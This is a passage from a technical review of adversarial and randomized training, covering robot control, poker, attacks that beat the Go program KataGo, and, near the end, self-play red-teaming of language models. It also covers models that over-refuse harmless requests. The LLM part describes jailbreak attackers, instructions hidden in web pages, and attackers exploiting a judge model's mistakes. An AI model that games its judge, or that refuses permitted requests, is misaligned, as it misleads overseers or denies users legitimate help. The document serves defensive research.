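Vinitsky and colleagues also included randomization in their tests of adversary populations. To train the randomized policies, they drew two multipliers at the start of each episode, one for the torso's mass and one for the friction of every body part. Both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the mass multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction multiplier from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives average returns over ten seeds on the eight held-out tests.

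| Robot | Plain training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3613 |

Randomization had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the ranges that Vinitsky and colleagues used to tune all the methods. The held-out tests assigned the highest and lowest friction values from those ranges to different parts of the body. Training against three adversaries, which changed only the motor commands, still came within 3 percent of randomization on Hopper, a gap too small to establish a winner because the held-out tests varied widely in difficulty. On Ant, randomization was about 10 percent ahead.

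In HalfCheetah, surprisingly, the policy trained with randomization did worse than the one trained without it, even on the range it had trained on, with an average return of 3864 compared with 5659. The randomized policy did much better at low friction than at high friction, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that it sacrificed some conditions to do well in others, as an average objective allows. But such a trade can't explain a lower average over the whole range, because that average is what the objective maximizes. Since plain training found a policy with a higher average, the randomized training must have stopped far short of its own optimum. Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that optimization difficulties were partly responsible.

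They then trained a randomized policy with friction multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, and this time randomization was the most robust method. The new range is centred on the normal friction of 1, which the old range left out, and it omits the slipperiest floors. Either change could have made learning easier. The adversaries didn't require the designer to choose a friction range, although the designer still had to limit their strength.

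Randomization might also have done better with policies that had memory. The agents in these experiments saw only the current observation and their last action, so they had little chance to identify the friction and adapt to it. Vinitsky and colleagues leave memory and real robots to future work.

### How wide should the ranges be?

Hamed and colleagues tested the effect of range width more systematically, on 18 simulated control tasks. They compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomization and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges. The table shows the multipliers for three of the five properties they varied, leaving out damping and motor strength.

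| Condition | Mass | Friction | Length of body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

One test used the narrow ranges, and the shifted test used values outside them. Only the broad and extensive ranges included every value in the shifted test, but they did not consistently beat the narrower ranges there. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well on the shifted test even though training had included none of that test's simulators. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none consistently benefited more than the others.

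A range can include a condition that the policy rarely encounters in training. If the program draws the five multipliers independently, all five fall inside the shifted test's ranges in about one episode in 32 under broad randomization and about one in 520 under extensive randomization. The remaining episodes may still provide useful training, but they also require the policy to handle conditions that never appear in the test.

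The transfer results come from the best training run for each setting, so a typical run could do worse. Hamed and colleagues also transferred policies only between versions of the same simulator, so they did not test the effect of errors that all the versions share.

In the linear system from the earlier example, where $a$ was 1.1 or −1.1, a single memoryless linear controller can stabilize every value of $a$ in a range only if the range is less than 2 wide.

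In such problems, the average objective includes a worst-case requirement that every sampled system be stable, because an unstable system has an infinite long-run cost and a single one makes the average infinite. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) use this average to improve a controller step by step. They prove that there is always a step size that keeps every sampled system stable, provided that the first controller stabilizes all of them. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the distribution. Most simulated robots lack even this protection, because episodes are finite and a fall in one simulator lowers the average return only a little.

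Wide ranges can also reduce precision. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different machines may choose actions that are safe on all of them but too cautious for the normal robot. He recommends measuring the important properties first, then randomizing only the uncertainty that remains. The ranges should also account for dependencies between parameters. For example, a heavier load usually changes a robot's inertia and balance as well as its mass, so drawing these parameters independently would include some robots that nobody could build.

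### Letting an algorithm choose the distribution

Automatic domain randomization adjusts the ranges during training. Active domain randomization, which Bhairav Mehta and coauthors proposed in 2019, trains a population of adversaries to pick the simulator's parameters. An extra term in their updates keeps the adversaries different from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the adversaries' reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two kinds of data apart, and not from the protagonist's losses. Active domain randomization therefore searches for useful simulators but does not aim for a maximin policy.

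Other methods fit the distribution to recordings from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that makes the recorded transitions as likely as possible. For transitions $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$ and a distribution $p_\phi$ with adjustable mean and spread, it solves

$$\max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

Policy training then draws its simulators from the fitted distribution.

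Suppose a simulator predicts that a pushed block slides $\xi$ centimetres, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If $\xi$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted distances have mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$. The best fit sets $\mu$ to the average recorded distance and $\sigma^2$ to the recorded variance minus 1, or to zero if that is negative. For example, a recorded variance of 1.5 gives $\sigma^2=0.5$.

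The fitted spread therefore measures variation that the simulator's own noise can't explain, not the designer's uncertainty. A single recorded push has no variance, so the fit gives $\sigma^2=0$ and the policy trains on one simulator, even though one push reveals very little about friction. A designer with few recordings should add some spread by hand or use a Bayesian method, which keeps the distribution wide until there is enough data to narrow it.

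Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The main conditions are that the true system belongs to the family of simulators and that the recordings are enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. If a robot never slipped during the recordings, for instance, many friction coefficients explain the data equally well, and the theorem guarantees only that the fitted distribution approaches the set of distributions that fit the data equally well. If the true system lies outside the family, the method still finds the best fit within the family, but that fit may be poor.

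Under the ideal conditions, the spread shrinks to zero, so the simulator is no longer randomized. This is right if the robot never changes. But if its joints will wear or it will carry new loads, the recordings won't include those changes, and the designer has to add them separately.

Fickinger and colleagues also summarize earlier tests of such methods. DROID adjusts a simulator until it reproduces a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a network to estimate which parameters are probable given recorded runs. DROPO, by Gabriele Tiboni and coauthors, fits a mean and a spread, as described above. In its own tests on standard benchmarks, DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomization. These results favour fitted distributions over uniform ones, but the tests did not include an adversary.

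### When pessimism obstructs the search

Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, found a case where a worst-case objective did worse than an average one. They used a planner rather than a trained policy. In their simulated task, a small round pusher had to move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. At each step, the planner generated 128 random command sequences, each half a second long, and simulated every sequence in up to 64 models with different friction, mass, contact behaviour and motor response. It ranked the sequences by their average cost, highest cost (the pessimistic rule) or lowest cost (the optimistic rule) across the models. The pusher carried out the first command of the best sequence, and the planner started again.

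In 20 trials per setting, the pessimistic rule generally did worst, and it got worse as the number of models grew. The optimistic rule was best or close to it. Esteban and colleagues explain this with two candidate sequences, one that costs 1, 8 and 9 in three models and another that costs 4 in each. The pessimistic rule picks the second, which may accomplish little, while the optimistic rule picks the first, which may make contact with the block and bring the goal closer. If the attempt fails, the planner can try again a moment later.

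This last point limits what the result shows about maximin policies. The pessimistic rule scored each sequence as if the pusher had to follow it to the end, even though the planner could revise it after the first command. The rule therefore overstated the harm of a failed attempt. A maximin policy accounts for its own later reactions, so it might accept the same risk. Esteban and colleagues call the work "extremely preliminary", since it covers one task and one planning method.

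Pessimism can also make policies harder to train. This can happen when EPOpt uses only the worst simulators from the start, or when RARL's adversary is too strong.

### Choosing and combining the two

Randomization is better supported when the unknown quantities stay fixed during a run, the designer can give plausible ranges for them, and the policy has memory. Masses, lengths and some delays are quantities of this kind. Lee points out that many simulators wait for the policy to return an action, whereas a real robot keeps moving while its computer works. At 50 commands per second, the robot has 20 milliseconds between commands, and even a short delay means each command responds to an outdated state. An engineer can measure the delay and randomize around it. An adversary that applies small forces would prepare the policy for this delay only indirectly.

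An adversary is probably the better choice when the disturbance can change or react during the run, as an opponent can, or when the designer can limit the strength of the disturbances but can't say how likely they are. It can also find damaging combinations that random sampling rarely produces. The evidence favours using a population of adversaries over a single one, because protagonists easily overfit to one opponent.

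A designer can also use both at once, for example by randomizing the robot's mass while an adversary pushes it. If $\nu$ is the adversary's policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi,\nu,P_\xi)\big].$$

Here the adversary must use the same policy in every simulator. If the designer lets it see $\xi$, it can choose a different attack for each robot, and the protagonist's guarantee can only become lower:

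$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\Big[\min_\nu R(\pi,\nu,P_\xi)\Big]\ \le\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi,\nu,P_\xi)\big].$$

Hiding $\xi$ from the adversary is more realistic when the adversary represents wind, which doesn't depend on the robot's mass. Revealing $\xi$ makes sense if a real opponent could inspect the robot first.

Kim and Sreenath's RAPO combines the methods differently, by giving more weight to the randomized simulators where the protagonist does badly. In their small quadrotor test, RAPO crashed less often than either randomization or RARL.

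Even a designer who trains only with randomization can use an adversary for testing. In the earlier example, where failure requires five parameters to each lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, 10,000 random tests would miss the failure about 90 percent of the time. If the return falls gradually toward that corner, an adversary searching the same ranges could find the failure in far fewer trials. The designer can then decide whether a robot with those parameters is plausible enough to be given more weight in training.

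## What does an unexploitable policy gain against other players?

In the examples so far, the second player mostly stood for physics, weather or a simulator's settings. In poker or Go, it is a real opponent, who may be weak or predictable. A maximin policy protects a player against the strongest possible opponent, but it is not designed to take advantage of a weak one.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

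In a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$, an equilibrium policy earns at least $v$ on average against every opponent policy $\nu$, even if the player knows nothing about the opponent. By the minimax theorem, no policy can guarantee more. If the game is symmetric, $v$ is 0, so the player at least breaks even on average. The guarantee does not extend to games with more players, where two players can work together against a third, or to games with shared interests, where players may need to match each other's choices.

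In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. It scores exactly 0 on average against every opponent, even one that always plays rock. In other games, an equilibrium policy gains from some mistakes. If the rules also allowed a move called string, which loses to the other three, the equilibrium policy would stay the same and would score 1 each time the opponent chose string. It gains when an opponent plays a move that is bad in itself, but not when an opponent plays reasonable moves in the wrong proportions.

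Now suppose the player expects an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper earns $1/2-1/4=0.25$ per round, but an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. A more careful player can tilt the equilibrium policy slightly, playing rock with probability $1/3$, paper with $1/3+e$ and scissors with $1/3-e$. Rock earns 0 on average against the expected opponent, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25, so the tilted policy earns

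$$\frac14\Big(\frac13+e\Big)-\frac14\Big(\frac13-e\Big)=\frac e2 .$$

Its worst case is a loss of $e$ per round, against an opponent who always plays paper or always plays scissors.

| Policy | Expected opponent | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt of $e=0.1$ | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Tilt of $e=1/3$ | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

At $e=1/3$ the player has stopped playing scissors and can only exploit the opponent further by replacing rock with paper. Each unit of risk adds half a unit of expected profit up to that point, but only an eighth of a unit after it.

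How far to move from the equilibrium policy toward the best response depends on the probability $q$ that the model of the opponent is right. Suppose that when the model is wrong, the opponent plays the most damaging reply. Always playing paper, the best response to the model, then beats the equilibrium policy if $0.25q>1-q$, which requires $q$ to be above 80 percent. A tilt of any size $e$ beats the equilibrium policy if $eq/2>e(1-q)$, which requires $q$ to be above two-thirds. At 85 percent, always playing paper earns 0.063 on average, but a tilt of $1/3$ earns 0.092. Always playing paper becomes the best choice only when $q$ is above eight-ninths.

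### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, turned this compromise into a method for large games. They assume that the opponent follows a model $\hat\nu$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as it likes. The player's best policy in this modified game is a restricted Nash response:

$$\max_\pi\Big[p\,R(\pi,\hat\nu)+(1-p)\,\min_\nu R(\pi,\nu)\Big].$$

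With $p=0$ this is the maximin policy, and with $p=1$ it is the best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, $p$ corresponds to $q$. The method is therefore worst-case training with an uncertainty set of all opponents that follow the model at least a fraction $p$ of the time.

They prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model. The free part of the opponent's play cannot change what the model does, so it simply exploits the player as much as possible. If the player's exploitability is $\varepsilon$, its total is

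$$p\,R(\pi,\hat\nu)+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Any other policy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ earns at least as much as $\pi$ in the second term. If it also earned more against the model, its total would be higher, and $\pi$ would not be the best policy in the modified game.

Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling's earlier method limited $\varepsilon$ directly, but it required so much computation that researchers had used it only for rock-paper-scissors. A restricted Nash response needs only an ordinary equilibrium solver. The programmer adds a hidden coin flip before each hand to determine whether the opponent has to follow the model.

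### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so they computed policies for a simplified version with 6.45 billion states, which treats similar hands as identical. To model an opponent, they typically recorded 5 million hands of its play against a simple program that called and raised equally often, then counted how often the opponent chose each action in each situation. They set $p$ separately for each model so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 0.1 small bets per hand. A player who always folds loses 0.75 small bets per hand.

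The table gives winnings in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The first number in each cell is the result against that row's program, and the second is the average against the other seven programs in the tournament, calculated from the published results. A60 and A80 were failed experiments with large weaknesses. The others were attempts at equilibrium play.

| Program | Near-equilibrium player | Best response to this program | Restricted Nash response |
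|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 / 59 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 / 46 | 330 / −63 | 234 / 32 |
| A60 | 93 / 51 | 2170 / −472 | 582 / 7 |
| A80 | 41 / 58 | 1048 / −318 | 293 / 11 |
| S1239 | 70 / 54 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 |
| S1399 | 68 / 54 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 |
| S2298 | 17 / 62 | 33 / −2 | 31 / 57 |

The near-equilibrium player beat all seven programs, but it won only 93 from A60, about 4 percent of what the best response to A60 won. The best responses that Johanson and colleagues had computed for the other programs all lost to A60, the weakest player in the group.

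Restricted Nash responses won much more from the program they modelled than the near-equilibrium player did, without the heavy losses elsewhere. But every restricted response did worse against the other programs than the near-equilibrium player. The gap was only 2 to 4 for responses to the three S programs, but more than 40 for responses to A60 and A80. If the other seven programs are equally likely opponents, the restricted response to A60 is worth using when the chance of meeting A60 is above about 8 percent. For the best response, the threshold is about 20 percent.

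A player can also learn during a match which response to use. Johanson and colleagues tested an algorithm that chose among four restricted responses in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium player. The same algorithm did poorly when it chose among four best responses. This suggests that the restricted responses exploited weaknesses that several programs shared, although two new opponents are a small test.

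### Risking only earlier winnings

A restricted Nash response can lose $\varepsilon$ in every hand for as long as its model of the opponent is wrong. Safe exploitation, studied in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), is stricter. The player may try to exploit the opponent but must still guarantee at least the value of the game in expectation (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

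One way to meet this standard in a repeated game is to keep a budget $k$, which starts at 0:

1. Choose any policy $\pi$ whose exploitability is at most $k$.
2. Play a round and observe the opponent's move $b$.
3. Add $R(\pi,b)-v$ to the budget, where $R(\pi,b)$ is the average result of $\pi$ against that move.

The budget cannot become negative, because a policy with exploitability of at most $k$ earns at least $v-k$ on average against any move. After $T$ rounds, the player's expected total payoff is $Tv$ plus the expected budget, so it is at least $Tv$.

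The budget has to count expected winnings, because actual winnings may be luck. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors starts with the equilibrium policy and, if it wins the first round, risks that win by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows the plan plays scissors. The first round is worth 0 on average, and the player loses the second round in the one-third of cases where it won the first. Its expected total is therefore $-1/3$, below the game's value of 0.

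In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, safe exploitation is impossible under this rule. The equilibrium policy earns exactly 0 against every move, so the budget never grows, no matter how predictable the opponent is. If the rules allow string, an opponent who plays it once adds 1 to the budget. The player can then risk all of it on one round of paper, or use a tilt of 0.1 for at least ten rounds.

Poker offers more such gifts, since an opponent can make outright mistakes such as folding a very strong hand. But if the opponent folds without showing its cards, the player cannot tell how large the mistake was. To stay safe, the player has to assume the opponent held the cards that would add least to the player's budget.

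Safe exploitation is harder in large games. Jeary and Turrini note that it has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance, whereas programs for no-limit hold'em rely on simplified versions of the game. A program that starts from an approximate equilibrium cannot guarantee the game's exact value, even before it tries to exploit anyone. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a weaker standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the program more exploitable than it would otherwise have been. The paper reports that its search method was less exploitable and better at exploiting opponents than earlier methods in common poker games. The weaker standard is practical, but it gives no absolute protection if the starting policy is poor.

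### Are strong self-play agents unexploitable?

Many of the best game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but in practice training may cycle between strategies or stop at a policy that beats its past versions and still has a weakness none of them exploited.

Adam Gleave and coauthors looked for such weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They froze agents that had learned contests between simulated robots, then trained an attacker against each one that could act only through its own body. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the attackers needed only 3 percent as many training steps as the original agents. In one contest, the attacker was supposed to stop the other robot from getting past. It fell over and curled up,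 and the other robot lost its balance. When Gleave and coauthors retrained the losing agent against this attacker, it learned to cope, but a newly trained attacker could still beat it. The retrained agent also did worse against normal opponents.

These victims played below human level, so their weaknesses might have reflected a general lack of skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a better test because it is far stronger than the best human players. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

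In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to end the game too early under the scoring rules. With a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

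They then trained a second attacker against the restricted version, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker won by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo had wrongly judged to be safe. It beat the unrestricted KataGo in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour for a single move on a good home computer.

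If each player takes each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50 percent win rate, which an equilibrium policy would guarantee. KataGo won 2.7 percent of its games against the attacker at 4,096 visits, more than 47 percentage points below that guarantee. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

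### Defences for Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In one test at 32 visits, the original attacker then won none of 50 games. After Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against the updated program, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table compares the win rates of earlier attackers with those of new attackers trained against the defended program. The last column shows how much search the defender used against the new attacker. It often used less against the earlier ones.

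| Defence | Earlier attacker | New attacker | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network design | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All the new attackers in the table still relied on rings of stones. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although it did less well against deeper search. A defender that handled rings correctly would therefore still have been vulnerable.

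In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo, as RARL does. KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but not a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. This attacker was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender, and it won 81 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, so the defence made KataGo harder to attack when it could search deeply.

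KataGo's losses to these attackers reveal serious blunders, because a competent human would easily defeat their strategy. The attackers' win rates of 42 and 47 percent do not prove that KataGo is exploitable in the technical sense, since an equal opponent would win half the games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the three defences made the programs as robust as a human player.

The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network processes the board through small overlapping patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this makes large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the program had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents with the same blind spot is unlikely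 to correct it. The experiment does not establish this, because it changed the network and kept self-play.

The defences worked well against attacks included in KataGo's training, so training against a large enough collection might eventually leave few weaknesses. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times as much as was needed to train the defender against them.

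### Training against a population

If self-play fails because the opponents are too similar, training against varied opponents should help, as training against populations of adversaries sometimes did in robot control. Czempin and Gleave trained an agent against several opponents with different random starting weights. They then froze the agent and measured how long a new attacker had to train to outperform it.

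In a small game of laser tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat an agent that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Training the agent against 80 opponents nearly doubled the steps the attacker needed, but attackers that kept training eventually beat these agents too. This method required 81 times as much computation as self-play, because each opponent trained for as long as the agent. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average return fell later in training, probably because their learning became unstable. A single measurement at the end would therefore have made self-play look safer than it was.

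The second game involved two players and two landmarks, only one of which was the real target. Training against two opponents made the agent much more robust than self-play did, and adding more, up to 16, gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Go may allow a great many, but they did not test Go.

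### A claimed proof of robustness

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) claims the first provable defence against adversarial policies. The method keeps several policies for each player, two in the main experiments. In every round, each policy trains against the opposing policy that currently does best against it. According to the paper, training converges to an approximate equilibrium if the learning rate is bounded and the estimated value function is smooth. The remaining error is the error in the value estimates, which shrinks with more data.

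An exact equilibrium would provide the claimed protection, but the argument that training reaches one is weak. It shows that each update reduces a gap measured against the opponents selected in the previous round. The updated policies may have new weaknesses, and the stronger of two candidate opponents may be much weaker than the strongest possible one.

One of the paper's own test games illustrates the problem. The first player chooses $x$ and the second chooses $y$, both between −50 and 50. The first player tries to minimize, and the second to maximize,

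$$f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2 .$$

Guo and colleagues list $x=6$, $y=0$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL finds it. At that point $f$ is −108. If the first player switches to $x=-50$, $f$ drops to −147,500, so the point is an equilibrium only against small changes. The second player could have kept $f$ at or above −22,500 by choosing $y=\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71.

Guo and colleagues tested PATROL by training attackers with two existing methods in four contests between simulated robots, in Pong and in the strategy game StarCraft II. The attackers generally won less often against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, though there was little difference in a wrestling match between four-legged robots. They also won less often against PATROL's policies than the opponents those policies had trained with did. These results are evidence of better robustness, but the researchers used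 the same attacker settings against every defence, and an attacker tuned to PATROL might have done better.

Even a valid equilibrium guarantee may allow frequent losses. In the contest where one robot must get past another, one of PATROL's two policies won only 24 percent of games against the other. If the pair were an exact equilibrium, the weaker policy would be guaranteed a win rate of only 24 percent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot promise any particular win rate, and that the guarantee does not hold for games in which players take turns, so it would not cover Go or poker.

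## Has worst-case training been applied to language models?

Like a Go program, a language model in public use faces opponents. Some users look for prompts that get it to help with something harmful, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models against such opponents, mostly models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

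The protagonist is the language model, usually called the defender, and its action is a complete response. The adversary, or attacker, is usually another language model that writes prompts. In most of these methods each side moves only once, but there are too many possible prompts to list. An adversary can also alter the output of the defender's tools, such as a search engine, or change the weight given to each training example.

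Because no physics engine can calculate the reward for a language model's response, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a judge model that scores each response from 1, for a safe refusal, to 5, for full compliance with a forbidden request. When the correct output is known, fixed rules can replace the judge. The players can learn to exploit a learned judge's mistakes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender no reward if more than 30 percent of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, since such an answer might fool the judge.

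### Fluent attackers and helpful defenders

If the defender only had to avoid harmful responses, it could win by refusing every request. The attacker could also drift away from the kind of prompts the designer intended. Researchers add rewards to prevent both problems, but these rewards can make the game no longer zero-sum.

Suppose the attacker earns $-R(\pi,\nu)+g(\nu)$, where $R$ is the defender's return and $g$ is a bonus for fluent prompts. The defender cannot affect $g$, so subtracting it from the defender's score would not change its best choices. The players therefore behave as in a zero-sum game over $R-g$. If $v$ is the value of that game, an equilibrium defender $\pi^*$ satisfies

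$$R(\pi^*,\nu)\ \ge\ v+g(\nu)\qquad\text{for every attacker }\nu .$$

The bound is weakest against attackers that earn no bonus. Suppose fluent prompts succeed 10 percent of the time and gibberish 60 percent, and the attacker used in training earns 1 for a success and 0.6 for fluency. Fluent prompts then earn 0.7 on average and gibberish 0.6, so this attacker stays fluent. The defender never trains against gibberish, even though it is more vulnerable to gibberish and a real attacker has no reason to care about fluency.

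To keep the defender helpful, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix in harmless requests from a dataset and reward useful answers. The attacker plays no part in these requests, so the defender maximizes a worst-case score plus an average one. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) departs further from a zero-sum game. The attacker earns a bonus for kinds of attack that are rare among its earlier successes, and this bonus is halved if the attack fails. Because the bonus depends on the defender's response, the subtraction no longer works. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the game is general-sum, so the minimax theorem does not cover it.

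### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to play both sides. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of requests, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. Have the model, as attacker, rewrite half of each kind. It disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
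3. Have the model, as defender, answer all the requests.
4. Use a classifier to label whether each prompt is harmful, whether each response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. Update the model on its outputs in both roles together.

The defender's main reward combines $h$, for harmlessness, and $k$, for refusing only when it should. The attacker receives the opposite reward.

| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
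|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+k$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | $h-k$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-k$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h+k$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-k$ |

The attacker can therefore also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. It earns a separate reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both roles reason privately before they write and earn a small reward for using the required format.

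In Liu and colleagues' method, both roles learn from every batch, whereas RARL freezes one player while the other trains. They found it important to rescale the rewards separately for each role, since opposite signals update the same weights. They also mixed in examples of the original model's ordinary answers to preserve its conversational quality.

In a Nash equilibrium of the idealized game, the defender provably answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, and a refusal earns at least 0. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always earn −1. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, so the two could not be in equilibrium.

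A model that refuses everything also meets this guarantee. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues add the condition that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they state that the theorem still holds. The proof can then no longer use a defender that refuses everything, so it needs the assumption that some permitted defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

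The table shows results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
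| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

Training stopped many attacks and increased refusals only slightly, except in the Llama model, which had refused almost nothing before training and showed a larger increase. But the defenders were far from the equilibrium in the theorem. By the end of training, they gave harmless responses nearly 100 percent of the time against the attacker they had trained with, but 21 to 54 percent of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. Vinitsky and colleagues saw the same pattern when they swapped the adversaries of their simulated robots.

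Letting the attacker change during training helped against some attacks. On the 14-billion-parameter model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5 percent of the time after the same training with a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37.2 percent after self-play. On DAN, another collection of attacks, the two methods were about equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 percent.

Without the examples of ordinary answers, self-play lowered WildJailbreak's success rate further, to 27.2 percent, but the model's score on a chat benchmark fell from 36.9 to 21.0. The adversary probably did not cause this drop, because training on fixed attacks lowered the score almost as much, to 22.5. Self-play without private reasoning kept the score at 37.7, so the reasoning format seems to have caused most of the loss. However, removing private reasoning made the 8-billion-parameter Llama refuse nearly half of WildJailbreak's harmless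 requests.

### Newer methods and unfamiliar attackers

Several newer methods train the attacker and defender as two separate models. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender trains and then does the reverse. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, switches every ten updates and trains the attacker alone first. Without this initial training, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. In their tests with three seeds, skipping it raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, though the runs varied widely.

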